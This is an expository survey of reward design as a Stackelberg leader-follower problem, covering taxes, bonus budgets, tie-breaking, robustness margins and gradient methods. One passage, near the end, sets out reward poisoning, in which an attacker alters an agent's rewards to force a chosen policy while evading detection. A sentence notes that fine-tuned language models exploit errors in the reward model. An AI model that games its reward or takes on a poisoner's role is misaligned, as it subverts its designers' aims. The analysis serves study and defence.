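# Steering AI policies through the rewards they optimise: regulators, platforms and planners as Stackelberg leaders

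## The leader-follower problem and its relation to Stackelberg games and mechanism design

In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first, and a follower sees that move and chooses the response with the highest payoff for itself. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the idea in 1934 to describe competition between firms, and researchers have since applied it to AI systems. A regulator, platform or planner often cannot write the program whose behaviour it cares about, but it can change the program's rewards through a tax on some activity, a fine, or a rule about which products a marketplace displays. The program then optimises for the new rewards. The leader has to set the tax or rule before it sees the program's response, so it must predict that response in advance.

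Zhang, Chen and Parkes gave the problem a general form in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*. Most AI research is about designing the agent, but they take the agent as given, because it is a person with settled preferences or a robot constrained by its hardware. They ask what an interested party can achieve by making limited changes to the agent's surroundings. For example, a website might rearrange its interface so that users contribute more, or a network operator might change the bandwidth on its links.

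### Policies, rewards and what the leader can set

The usual model of a program that makes a series of choices is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, the probability of moving between states after each action, rewards, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The program looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

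*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a book-length survey of the common ground between game theory and reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward), gives a small example. An agent walks along a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell earns 1, no other move earns anything, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value v of the middle cell then satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × v, so v is about 0.976. The value of the left-hand cell is about 0.857. The best policy is to walk right from everywhere.

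Suppose a leader wants to keep the agent out of the right-hand cell and can charge a fine x for entering it. The fine is a reward parameter, a number the leader sets that changes the follower's reward. Entering now gives a reward of 1 − x. If the fine is below 1, the agent still moves right, because a small reward is better than none. If it is above 1, the agent stays away. A fine of 0.9 therefore removes nine-tenths of the agent's reward without changing its behaviour. With finitely many states and actions, the best policy changes in jumps as the parameter varies. At the jump, which here is a fine of exactly 1, the agent is indifferent between entering and staying out.

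In general, write x for the reward parameters, π for the follower's policy, F(π, x) for the follower's total reward and L(π, x) for the leader's objective. The leader's problem is:

> choose x to maximise L(π\*, x), where π\* is a policy that maximises F(π, x) over all π.

Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation problem is a constraint on another. The policy π\* is the follower's best response to x. The leader's best x and the follower's response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium. Usually the leader can choose x only from a permitted set. A tight budget, for instance, prevents it from inducing some policies.

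*Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) studies a version of this problem in an MDP. The agent has a reward R(s) for each state s. The interested party adds a payment Δ(s), and the agent chooses its policy as if its reward were R + Δ. The interested party values that policy using a separate reward function, G, which plays no part in the agent's planning.

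The parameters x affect the leader's objective directly, as when a bonus costs money, and indirectly, by changing the follower's response π\*. A leader that ignores the indirect effect treats the follower's behaviour as fixed, and in the later tax example it would have no reason to tax.

### What commitment is worth

A two-by-two game shows why moving first can help. In each cell the leader's payoff comes first.

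| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Suppose both move at once. Up gives the leader one more than Down whatever the follower does, so the leader plays Up. The follower can work this out and plays Left, which earns it 1 where Right would earn 0, and the leader gets 2.

If the leader instead commits to Down and the follower sees this, the follower's better reply is Right, and the leader gets 3. The leader gains by committing to an action that gives it a lower payoff than Up in every column. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, works through a game with the same structure and points out that stating an intention to play Down achieves nothing, because the leader would always do better to switch back to Up, and the follower, expecting that, plays Left. The leader therefore gains only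 if the commitment is absolute and the follower sees it before choosing.

The leader can do even better by committing to a mixed strategy. Suppose it plays Up with probability p. The follower then expects a payoff of p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so it plays Right whenever p is below one half. The leader's expected payoff is then 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which rises with p. It reaches 3.5 at p = 1/2, provided the follower, now indifferent, still plays Right.

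In the table, committing to plain Down raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3, which is two-thirds of the total gain of 1.5 from commitment. Garrido-Merchán uses the same payoffs but wrongly concludes that a leader restricted to deterministic choices captures none of that gain.

Conitzer distinguishes committing to a mixture from holding a lottery over commitments. If the leader tosses a coin and shows the result before the follower moves, the follower answers Up with Left and Down with Right, and the leader averages 2.5. The even mix earns the leader 3.5 only because the follower knows the odds but not the outcome. Inspectors use the same principle when they publish how often they inspect but not whom. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) lists security systems that agencies have deployed on this principle, including one at Los Angeles airport and one that plans patrols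 for the US Coast Guard. The followers there are people, so these deployments are little evidence of how an AI follower would respond.

Finding the best mixture is easy in a game written out as a table. In the method Conitzer describes, the leader takes each of the follower's actions in turn and finds the mixture with the highest payoff for itself among those that make that action a best response. It then chooses the best of these mixtures. In the game above, Left is a best response when p is at least one half. The leader then gets 1 + p, so its highest payoff is 2, from playing pure Up. Right is a best response when p is at most one half, and the leader's highest payoff is then 3.5. The search for each action is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. No comparably fast method is known for finding an equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

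*Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, by Conitzer and Korzhyk, gives a short proof of Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir's result that a leader able to commit to any mixture of actions earns at least as much as in any correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and each does best by following the advice. Ordinary equilibria are a special case. The guarantee can fail if the leader cannot randomise. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, a player that must commit openly to heads or tails is sure to lose. Zhang and colleagues get a different guarantee for a leader that sets reward parameters. They assume it may always leave the rewards unchanged, so if it predicts the response correctly, it can do at least as well as by not intervening.

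### Ties, and followers that nearly optimise

At the even mix, the follower earns one half from either action. The leader gets 3.5 if the follower plays Right, but if the follower plays Left the leader gets 1.5, less than it would get without commitment. Under optimistic tie-breaking, an indifferent follower is assumed to pick the action the leader likes best, and under pessimistic tie-breaking the one the leader likes least. Game theorists call the corresponding equilibria strong and weak.

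Most of the literature assumes optimism, which *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* calls unlikely to hold in real applications. The assumption is still defensible, because a leader can usually get almost the same payoff without it. A pessimistic leader can play Up with probability 0.49 instead of 0.5, so that the follower strictly prefers Right and the leader gets 3.49. By moving the probability closer to 0.5, the leader can get arbitrarily close to 3.5 without relying on the follower to break ties in its favour. Von Stengel and Zamir proved that, for almost all payoff tables, the best payoff under optimism equals the best payoff the leader can approach under pessimism.

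The defence leaves out how often the leader's best commitment is unstable, meaning that the follower has another best response that leaves the leader strictly worse off, as at p = ½. Bulinski and colleagues hold the follower's payoffs fixed and draw the leader's at random from a continuous distribution. With probability one, the leader's best commitment is unique, and it is either a single pure action or an unstable mixture. If the follower's payoffs are random too, the pure optimum is stable. They also show that the leader's loss at an unstable optimum is seldom trivial: when the leader's payoffs range between −W and W, the chance of an unstable optimum with a loss smaller than D shrinks in proportion to D/W.

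Moving p slightly below the point where the follower is indifferent deals with exact ties, but it does not protect the leader from a slightly careless follower, and trained programs are usually slightly careless. At p = 0.49, a follower that plays Left by mistake gives up only 0.02, while the leader loses 2. A wider margin helps. At p = 0.4, the follower would have to give up 0.2 to play Left, and the leader still gets 3.4 as long as the follower avoids mistakes of that size. The wider margin lowers the leader's payoff by only about a tenth of a point in this game, but the reduction may be larger in others.

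Work on reward design has tended to guard against unfavourable tie-breaking from the start. Zhang and colleagues define the leader's problem using whichever of the follower's best responses is worst for the leader, since the leader does not know how the follower breaks ties. Zhang and Parkes offer a variant in which the intended action must beat every alternative in every state by at least a small fixed amount.

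### Steering with a tax

Reward parameters often work more smoothly than this. Suppose a follower chooses how much of some activity to carry out, a, and earns 10a − a²/2 before tax. The leader charges x per unit, so the follower keeps

> 10a − a²/2 − xa.

An extra unit brings in 10 − a and costs x, so the follower stops where the two are equal, at a = 10 − x. The follower has only one best response to each tax, so ties no longer arise.

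Each unit also does harm worth 4 to other people. The follower pays the tax to the public, so it cancels out of total welfare, which is 10a − a²/2 − 4a, or 6a − a²/2. This is highest at a = 6. The leader can get the follower to choose 6 units by setting the tax at 4, which gives welfare of 18. With no tax, the follower chooses 10 units and welfare is 10.

The tax x can affect the leader's objective, welfare, directly or through the follower's response. Here the whole effect comes through the response, because with a held fixed the tax only moves money. Starting from no tax, a small increase in x raises welfare at a rate of 4, because the units the follower gives up were worth nothing to it at the margin and cost others 4 each.

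Now suppose the leader wrongly believes that each unit does harm worth 2, and sets the tax at 2. The follower chooses 8 units. Welfare is 6 × 8 − 32 = 16, which is 2 below the maximum. (In this example, a tax that differs from the true harm by e in either direction lowers welfare by e²/2.) The leader can't detect the error from the follower's behaviour, because it predicted 8 units and got 8. It calculates welfare as 32, twice the true figure, and will keep believing this until somebody measures the harm.

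### The duopoly, the announced function, the mechanism and the contract

Several older problems resemble this one closely enough that people use their names interchangeably, but they differ in what the leader chooses and what it knows.

In Stackelberg's original model the leader chooses a quantity. Suppose two firms sell the same good at a price of 12 minus their total output, with no costs. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm produces first, the other will produce half of whatever demand is left, so the first firm's best choice is 6. The rival then produces 3, and the profits are 18 and 9. Once the rival has settled on 3, the leader would earn more by cutting back to 4.5, so here too its advantage depends on being unable to change its choice. The leader never pays or charges the follower in this model, and influences it only by reducing the demand left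 for it.

In a reverse Stackelberg game, sometimes called an inverse Stackelberg game, the leader announces a function that specifies its response to each decision the follower might make. *Incentive Design and Utility Learning via Energy Disaggregation (2013)* sets out the leader's problem in two steps. The leader first finds the pair of decisions, its own and the follower's, that it would choose if it controlled both. It then looks for a function that makes the follower's part of that pair the follower's best decision and specifies the leader's part as the response.

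This is a stronger kind of power than ordinary commitment, as the two-by-two game shows. Suppose the leader announces that it will answer Left with Down, and Right with Up 99 times in 100 and Down the other time. Left then earns the follower nothing and Right earns it 0.01 on average, so the follower plays Right. The leader gets 3.99, compared with 2 from simultaneous play and 3.5 from the best ordinary commitment. *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers (2014)* uses an auxiliary contest, in which the follower tries to maximise its payoff, to describe the outcomes a leader can reach in this way. Intuitively, the leader need only offer slightly more than the follower could secure against a leader determined to punish it. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design (2026)* traces the approach to control theory, where researchers have long treated incentives as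 a form of feedback.

A per-unit tax belongs to this second family. The leader publishes a single rate, which sets the payment for every possible level of activity. At a rate of 4, the follower pays 4 for one unit, 8 for two, and so on. The tax is therefore a reverse Stackelberg function restricted to straight lines through zero. More generally, reward parameters select one function from a limited set.

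Mechanism design adds private information. The leader writes the rules of a game for players who know something it does not, such as what an item is worth to them. In the standard formulation, each player reports its private information, truthfully or not, and the rules turn the reports into an outcome and payments. The leader wants rules under which players do best by reporting honestly. The classic example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a bidder values the item at 10 and faces a rival bid of 7. Bidding 10 or 12 wins the item at a price of 7, while bidding 5 loses an item that is worth more to the bidder than its price. The bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price, so the bidder gains nothing by lying.

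Contract theory, or principal-agent theory, deals mainly with a different gap in what the leader knows. The leader cannot see the agent's action, only results that depend partly on luck, so it has to pay for results. For example, an owner sees whether a project succeeded but not how hard the manager worked. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their problem from this one by mostly assuming that the leader observes what the agent does. They also allow repeated dealings with the same agent and changes other than payments.

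### Is reward design mechanism design with one agent?

Garrido-Merchán argues that choosing rewards so that an agent's optimal policy is the desired one is "the mechanism design problem with a single agent", and calls the correspondence exact. The claim is worth testing because, if it held, decades of theorems about mechanisms would apply directly to reward design.

In both reward design and mechanism design, the designer starts from the behaviour it wants and solves for the payoffs. Both fields also fail in the same way. An agent that collects a high reward without doing what the designer intended is exploiting the rules, much as a bidder profits by lying in a badly designed auction. Some results carry over from mechanism design. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a standard scheme for group decisions, charges each participant for the harm its presence does to the others, which aligns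 each participant's interest with the group's. A tax of 4 on an activity that does harm worth 4 works by the same reasoning.

But the survey defines a mechanism as rules that map reported private information to an outcome and payments. If there is only one agent and the designer already knows its reward, the agent's report adds no information, so the designer doesn't have to ensure honesty and can simply pick the outcome it prefers. A reward designer with the same knowledge still has a problem to solve, because the agent chooses the actions. The designer has to find payoffs, among those it may use, that lead the agent's own planning to the outcome the designer wants. Zhang and Parkes prove that with a limit on payments this can be computationally hard even when the designer knows everything about the agent. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction informally. They describe mechanism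 design as mainly about getting private information from agents so that a central party can decide, whereas in their problem the agents take the actions.

Garrido-Merchán sorts correspondences into identities, reductions backed by a theorem, and structural analogies that hold only under conditions, and complains that the literature often presents analogies as identities. Without private information, the correspondence here looks like an analogy. Calling any set of rules that attaches payoffs to actions a mechanism would save the claim that it is exact, but mechanism design would then also include the tax, the reverse Stackelberg function and the contract, and "exact" would mean little.

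Private information brings the leader-follower problem closer to mechanism design. A leader that does not know the follower's costs can offer a menu of deals and infer the costs from the follower's choice, which is mechanism design with one agent. In Zhang and Parkes's method, the leader instead guesses the agent's reward function and offers payments that would work if the guess were right. If the agent does something unexpected, the leader rules out every reward function inconsistent with that behaviour and guesses again. The agent does not have to report anything. The method assumes, however, that the agent ignores how its current behaviour will affect later offers. An agent that thought ahead might hold out for better payments, and the leader would then need mechanism design.

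### Four assumptions behind the formula

The bilevel formula assumes that the leader knows the follower's objective. How much this matters depends on what the leader wants. Suppose the follower in the tax example earns 12 on the first unit, not 10 as the leader thought. A tax of 4 is still optimal, because the follower chooses 8 units, which is now the best level. The leader needs to know only the harm, because a tax equal to the harm makes the follower's after-tax earnings equal to welfare. But a leader that wanted to hold activity at 6 units would need to know the follower's earnings, since the right tax is 4 if the first unit earns 10 and 6 if it earns 12. Similarly, a fine in the corridor example is useless unless the leader knows roughly what entry is worth to the agent.

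The formula also assumes that the follower optimises fully. When the tax is 4, a follower that misjudges slightly and carries out 7 units lowers both its own payoff and welfare by half a point. In the two-by-two game, a mistake that lowered the follower's payoff by 0.02 lowered the leader's by 2. Programs that are still learning constantly make such mistakes, and a leader that adjusts the parameters while they learn is responding to behaviour that is still changing.

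A leader can also have trouble committing to the policy it announces. The leader in the tax example has no reason to change the tax once the activity has taken place, because doing so would not affect welfare. A treasury that wanted revenue would have a reason. If it announced a tax of 5 and saw 5 units of activity, it would collect 25, but it could then collect 30 by raising the tax to 6. A follower that expected this would do less from the start.

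The last assumption is that the leader's objective is right. When it is wrong, optimising it fully can do damage. Garrido-Merchán treats fine-tuning language models on human feedback as a leader-follower problem. The designers choose a reward model, fitted to people's judgements, and a penalty for straying from a reference version of the language model. Training then searches for the policy with the highest score after the penalty. If the reward model is wrong, good optimisation exploits its errors. Similarly, in the tax example, when the tax is set at the mistaken level of 2, a follower that optimises fully carries out 8 units and welfare is 16. If it stopped at 7, welfare would be 17.5. A penalty that keeps the trained model close to its reference can help in the same way, by limiting how far the follower pursues a wrong objective.

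## A limited bonus budget that redirects one agent

Zhang and Parkes used the term "policy teaching" for the problem of changing an agent's policy by adding rewards to its MDP. In their test case, a child leaves school, walks to the park and stays there. The parents want the child to come home, preferably without stopping at the park, and can place treats along the way. They cannot punish the child, and the expected total of treats they give out is limited. Zhang and Parkes set the limit high enough to get the child home after a visit to the park, but rarely high enough to get the child to walk straight home. They saw policy teaching as a first step in environment design, the wider study of changing an agent's surroundings.

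The problem is easier when the leader already knows which policy it wants. A target policy is optimal if, in every state, following it yields at least as much reward as taking any other action. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) shows that for a fixed target these conditions are linear in the bonuses, so a linear program can find suitable ones. The parents, though, would accept several routes home and want the best one within their budget, so they have to choose the route and the bonuses together. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 5²⁰ policies, or about 95 trillion. Zhang and Parkes's method avoids checking them one at a time, but it still took 4 to 7 minutes at that size on 2008 hardware, compared with about 20 seconds for 16 states.

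### Learning the agent's rewards from its behaviour

Suppose the child has a single choice, park or home, and the parents know only that the child prefers the park by some amount g between 0 and 8. They first offer a bonus of 4 for coming home. If the child comes home, g is at most 4, and otherwise it is at least 4. If they always offer the midpoint of the remaining range, each offer halves that range, and ten offers narrow it to less than 0.01.

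With many states, each policy the leader observes gives it a set of linear inequalities on the agent's rewards. In every state, following the policy must be worth at least as much to the agent as taking any other action once and then returning to the policy. Inferring rewards from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. The leader has to experiment with bonuses as well as watch the agent, because doubling all the agent's rewards would not change its behaviour but would double the bonus needed to change it.

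Zhang and Parkes's guess-and-test method can stop before it has identified the agent's rewards exactly. It considers only guesses under which a bonus within the budget would induce a better policy than the best seen so far. Each trial then either rules out the guess, along with all reward functions close to it, or gives the leader a better policy, so the search must end. In their simulations, the best way of choosing guesses needed fewer than seven trials on average. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* gives conditions for logarithmic convergence, the fast narrowing seen in the halving example, and tests its methods on a simulated advertising network.

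Each of Zhang and Parkes's averages covers only ten random cases, and the simulated agents planned perfectly. The method treats every observed choice as optimal, so one mistake by a less careful agent could lead the leader to rule out the agent's true rewards.

### A fixed budget of posted bonuses

*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) drops the learning problem and assumes that the leader knows the agent's rewards. One example is a navigation app that offers coupons to drivers who take less-used roads. The agent has a reward function Rᴬ and the leader has another, Rᴾ. Before the agent chooses its policy, the leader attaches a bonus Rᴮ(s, a) to each pair of a state s and an action a. The bonuses cannot be negative, and their sum cannot exceed a budget B. The agent then maximises its total of Rᴬ + Rᴮ over a fixed number of steps, and the leader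 receives the total of Rᴾ that this policy produces.

The budget limits the bonuses the leader posts. A bonus of 1 on an action the agent has a one-in-ten chance of reaching uses 1 of the budget, although the expected payment is only 0.1. In Zhang and Parkes's version, it would use 0.1, or slightly less after discounting. In both versions, money left in the budget is worth nothing to the leader.

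In Ben-Porat and colleagues' first example, the agent makes two moves, choosing left or right each time, and every move has a certain outcome. Three of the paths matter:

| Path | Agent's total | Leader's total | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's favourite | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Compromise | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Leader's favourite | 6 | 5 | 2 |

A budget of 1 is too small to move the agent to the leader's favourite path. The leader can instead put the whole budget on the second move of the compromise path, which brings that path's total to 8, level with the agent's favourite. If the agent breaks the tie in the leader's favour, the leader gets 3.5, its best result at this budget. A bonus on the first move would not redirect the agent, because both paths share that move and both totals would rise by 1.

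Ben-Porat and colleagues call a policy B-implementable if some permitted set of bonuses totalling at most B makes it a best response for the agent. The compromise is implementable with a budget of 1 but not with a budget of one half. Every implementable policy has a minimal implementation, which is the set of bonuses with the smallest total that makes the policy a best response. When every action has a deterministic outcome, that total is the agent's best payoff without bonuses minus its payoff without bonuses from the policy the leader wants, here 8 − 7 = 1. The agent ends up with 8, the same as without the leader, so the leader keeps the whole benefit of the change.

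### Choosing which behaviour to buy

The problem gets hard when the agent reaches states at random and the leader has to split its budget among several of them. Suppose the agent is equally likely to arrive in any of three states. In each state it can do nothing, which is worth 0 to both sides, or perform a task that benefits the leader. The effort of performing the task reduces the agent's reward by 6, 5 and 5 in the three states, and the tasks are worth 9, 7 and 7 to the leader. To get a task done, the leader must offer a bonus equal to that reduction, and the budget is 10.

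The first task gives the most benefit per unit of bonus. Paying for it leaves 4 in the budget, too little for either of the others, so the leader's expected payoff is 9/3 = 3. Paying for the other two instead uses the whole budget and gives an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.7. With 30 such states, there would be more than a billion combinations to consider.

This is the knapsack problem, in which a packer chooses the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. It is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. Ben-Porat and colleagues show how to turn any knapsack problem into a bonus problem of this form, so the bonus problem is NP-hard too. Zhang and Parkes's earlier proof also used knapsack, with the agent meeting the items one after another. An unlimited budget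 would make the knapsack example easy, because the leader could pay for every task.

The agent's response to a bonus changes in jumps, as it does with the fine in the corridor. In the path example, the leader gets 2 with a bonus of 0.99 on the compromise and 3.5 with a bonus of 1. Methods that improve the bonuses in small steps therefore have no signal to follow while the bonus is below 1, and gradient methods need a follower that responds more smoothly.

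### What the two approximation algorithms guarantee

Ben-Porat and colleagues found two broad classes of MDP in which an algorithm can get provably close to the best result in reasonable time. One class consists of trees, where each state can be reached directly from only one earlier state, though chance may still decide which branch the agent takes. The algorithm divides the budget into small steps and works back from the ends of the branches. For each state and each possible share of the budget, it records the highest payoff the leader can get from there on. It can treat the states separately because a minimal implementation leaves the agent exactly as well off as before in every state, so bonuses further along don't affect the bonus needed to change the agent's action earlier on. The leader gets at least as much as it would from the best use of a budget B, but may need a slightly larger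 budget, B(1 + α). The leader can make α as small as it likes, but halving it multiplies the bound on the running time by eight.

The other class is deterministic processes with a fixed number of steps, H. Several routes may now lead to the same state, so the algorithm cannot divide the budget among branches. It again works back from the end, but for each state it lists the pairs of totals that the agent and the leader could get from there, with the agent's total first. It discards a pair if another is at least as good for both and better for one. At the starting state, it picks the pair with the highest total for the leader among those that leave the agent within B of its best total. The three paths in the table give the pairs (8, 2), (7, 3.5) and (6, 5). Only the first two are within a budget of 1, and the algorithm picks (7, 3.5).

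If all rewards are multiples of a small number ε, the second algorithm finds the exact optimum. Otherwise it rounds the rewards, and it may need up to Hε more budget and still fall short of the best payoff by up to Hε. With H = 5 steps and ε = 0.01, the extra budget and the shortfall are each at most 0.05. In simulations on 10,000 random five-step processes, the algorithm's results approached the optimum as ε shrank. Ben-Porat and colleagues drew the two sides' rewards independently, so these tests are weak evidence about cases where the leader and the agent want opposite things.

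The formal theorems state that these payoffs hold for any best response the agent picks, which is too strong. The algorithms give exactly the minimal bonus, so the agent's original policy remains a best response. In the path example, the agent can break the tie by staying on its favourite path, and the leader then gets 2.

### Ties and careless agents

Ben-Porat and colleagues propose breaking ties by adding a tiny bonus to each action of the intended policy, which works only if the leader has budget left over. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which it has none. An agent on a grid can reach a goal worth 3, or a goal worth 2 by a route that passes the one square where the leader may place a reward. The leader earns 1 if the agent visits that square, and its budget is 1. Even spending the whole budget only makes both routes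 worth 3, so the leader can't break the tie, and it earns 1 or 0 depending on which route the agent takes.

Wu and colleagues fix this by choosing bonuses well inside the range over which the intended policy stays optimal. If the leader in the path example spent its whole budget of 1.2 on the compromise, that path would be worth 8.2 to the agent. The agent could then misjudge the bonus by less than 0.2 and still choose the compromise. Wu and colleagues call this allowance the margin and show how to find the bonuses that make it largest. They prove that a choice with a positive margin exists exactly when the leader can reach its best payoff without using up its budget. The proof covers leaders that want the agent to visit the places where they can put rewards, such as a network's defender who plants decoys for intruders. For leaders with other aims, the exact condition is still unknown.

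In a simulated network with two decoys and a budget of 4, the standard method spent 1.218, with a predicted payoff to the defender of 0.655. When near-ties went against the defender, the payoff fell to 0.248, but the robust method kept it at 0.655. To do so, the robust method spent the entire budget, more than three times as much as the standard method. The model does not count spending against the defender, but the difference would matter to a defender that could keep unspent budget. On one of the two grids that Wu and colleagues tried, the two methods performed almost equally well, so the standard solution is not always fragile.

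Agents that do not fully optimise pose a similar problem. Wu and colleagues use a model called quantal response, in which an agent choosing between options worth u and w picks them with probabilities proportional to exp(u/τ) and exp(w/τ). A larger τ means a more careless agent. If τ = 0.1 and the agent is choosing between its favourite path and the compromise, it now takes the compromise only half the time when the bonus is 1, and the leader averages 2.75. Raising the bonus to 1.3 increases the share to about 95 per cent and the leader's average to 3.43.

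When the agent is careless, the leader's payoff rises smoothly with the bonus, which can make the leader's calculation easier. According to Ben-Porat and colleagues, Yu and Ho used this in *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers* (2022), where the agent's bounded rationality makes the leader's task a continuous optimisation problem. Ben-Porat and colleagues themselves consider an agent that accepts a small loss, but they assume it does so for the leader's benefit.

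A leader that wrongly assumes a perfect optimiser can still do fairly well if its bonuses have a margin. Wu and colleagues prove that it keeps at least the following share of its best payoff:

> 1 − 2τ log|A| / (b(1 − γ))

Here |A| is the number of actions, γ is the discount factor, and b is the gap between the agent's best payoff and the next best it could get without randomising. With four actions, γ = 0.9, b = 0.1 and τ = 0.001, the guaranteed share is 72 per cent. For much larger τ, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

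The simulated network did better than the formula suggests. At τ = 0.1, the robust bonuses earned the defender 0.583 and the standard ones 0.407, while a defender that knew τ could have earned 0.620. But on the smaller grid, at the same τ, the agent was too careless for any bonus within the budget to steer it. Even the best bonuses earned only about 0.001 there, so a margin could not help much.

### Ruling out actions, and tampering with rewards

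A leader may care mainly that the agent never takes certain actions. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies a designer with a list of forbidden actions for each state. The designer can raise or lower any reward, and it tries to keep the changes small, measured by the square root of the sum of their squares, while having the agent do well by the original rewards. The new rewards must ensure that every policy scoring within a small margin of the best avoids the forbidden actions in all the states it visits, so the design does not rely on the agent breaking ties favourably or planning perfectly.

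When the agent's actions do not affect which state comes next, the designer can deal with each state separately. Suppose an allowed action has a reward of 3, a forbidden one has a reward of 5, and the designer wants the allowed action's reward to be higher by 0.2. The smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, raises the allowed action's reward to 4.1 and lowers the forbidden one's to 3.9, a distance of about 1.56. Lowering only the forbidden action's reward, to 2.8, would be a change of 2.2.

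In general, though, the problem is NP-hard even to approximate. Unless all NP-hard problems of this kind have fast solutions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a cost within a factor of roughly the square root of the number of state-action pairs. With 10,000 pairs, that factor is close to 100.

Forbidding a few actions is harder than dictating the agent's whole policy, because a ban may leave an enormous number of policies open, and the designer has to find one that a small bonus can induce. The parents who would accept several routes home faced the same difficulty.

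If only one policy is acceptable, the designer's problem becomes the one that an attacker solves in reward poisoning. The attacker tampers with the rewards that a program optimises, so that the program adopts a policy of the attacker's choosing. Write R̄ for the original rewards and R for the altered ones:

> choose R to minimise ‖R − R̄‖, subject to every near-optimal policy under R following the target.

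The mathematics is the same whether the target is safe or harmful, though a regulator keeps the changes small to save money and an attacker does so to avoid detection. The attacker has the easier computation because it has already picked its target. Banihashem and colleagues report that earlier researchers could solve a restricted version of the attack efficiently, and give a fast approximate algorithm for a more general version. The margin that Wu and colleagues build in against misperception also gives some protection, because an attacker whose total changes to the leader's bonuses are smaller than the margin cannot change the leader's payoff.

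## Tuning reward parameters by gradient in a grid world and a language model

A gradient method measures how a tiny change in the bonus affects the leader's payoff, then moves the bonus in the direction that raises it. In the previous section's path example, the method finds no such direction because a perfectly optimising agent switches paths abruptly. With a bonus of x on the compromise, the agent compares a total of 8 for the favourite path with 7 + x for the compromise, and the leader earns 2 from the former and 3.5 from the latter. The compromise's total rises smoothly with x, but the agent's choice changes only when x passes 1.

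### A reward for randomness

Researchers smooth the agent's response by paying it a little to act unpredictably. They measure unpredictability by entropy. For an agent that takes the compromise with probability p, the entropy is

> H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This is zero if the agent always takes the same path and highest if it tosses a fair coin. With a weight of λ on entropy, the agent maximises

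> p(7 + x) + (1 − p)8 + λH(p).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives x − 1 = λ log(p/(1 − p)), so

> p = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − x)/λ)).

With λ = 0.1, the agent takes the compromise 12 per cent of the time at a bonus of 0.8, half the time at 1 and 88 per cent of the time at 1.2. The entropy term curves downwards everywhere, so the best response is unique even at a bonus of 1, and the leader no longer has to guess how the agent breaks ties.

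The formula is the quantal response model from the previous section, with λ in place of τ. It described a careless agent there, but here it describes one that fully optimises a slightly different reward. Garrido-Merchán lists the two ideas as counterparts in game theory and reinforcement learning.

In an MDP with many states, let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect, including future entropy rewards, if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Its best response is a softmax policy, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024) build their method on this policy in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, and cite earlier proofs that the smoothed problem approaches the original one as λ shrinks to zero. Several standard training algorithms maximise a reward with an entropy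 term, so the assumption is natural for some AI followers. For followers without that term, it is an approximation.

### The direct effect and the effect through the response

Suppose that posting a bonus of x costs the leader x, whether or not the agent collects it. The leader's payoff is then 2 + 1.5p − x, and its slope is

> −1 + 1.5 × p(1 − p)/λ.

The hypergradient is the sum of two terms. The first, −1, is the direct effect, because raising the bonus lowers the leader's objective one for one while the agent's behaviour stays fixed. The second is the effect through the agent's response. The probability that the agent chooses the compromise rises with the bonus at a rate of p(1 − p)/λ, and each unit of that probability is worth 1.5 to the leader.

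At a bonus of 1, with λ = 0.1, the slope is −1 + 3.75 = 2.75, so the leader should raise the bonus. The payoff peaks at a bonus of about 1.26, where the leader earns 2.14. But at a bonus of zero, the agent almost never takes the compromise, so the second term is below 0.001 and the slope is almost exactly −1. A gradient method that starts at zero stays there, and the leader earns 2. To reach the peak, it would have to pass through a bonus of 0.74, where the payoff is only 1.36.

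A larger λ spreads the agent's response over a wider range of bonuses, but it also changes the problem. At λ = 0.5 the second term never exceeds 0.75, so the slope is negative everywhere and the leader does best by offering no bonus.

The general formula takes three steps. The chain rule splits the slope of the leader's objective L into the direct effect ∂L/∂x and a sum over states and actions, in which each term is the value to the leader of a more frequent action multiplied by the change in its frequency. The softmax formula then supplies the change in frequency. Let V(s) be the most the agent can expect from state s, and A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) the advantage of action a. The softmax probability π(a|s) equals exp(A(s, a)/λ), so its derivative is π(a|s)/λ times the derivative of A. This gives

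> dL/dx = ∂L/∂x + (1/λ) Σ (∂L/∂π(a|s)) × π(a|s) × ∂A(s, a)/∂x,

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a.

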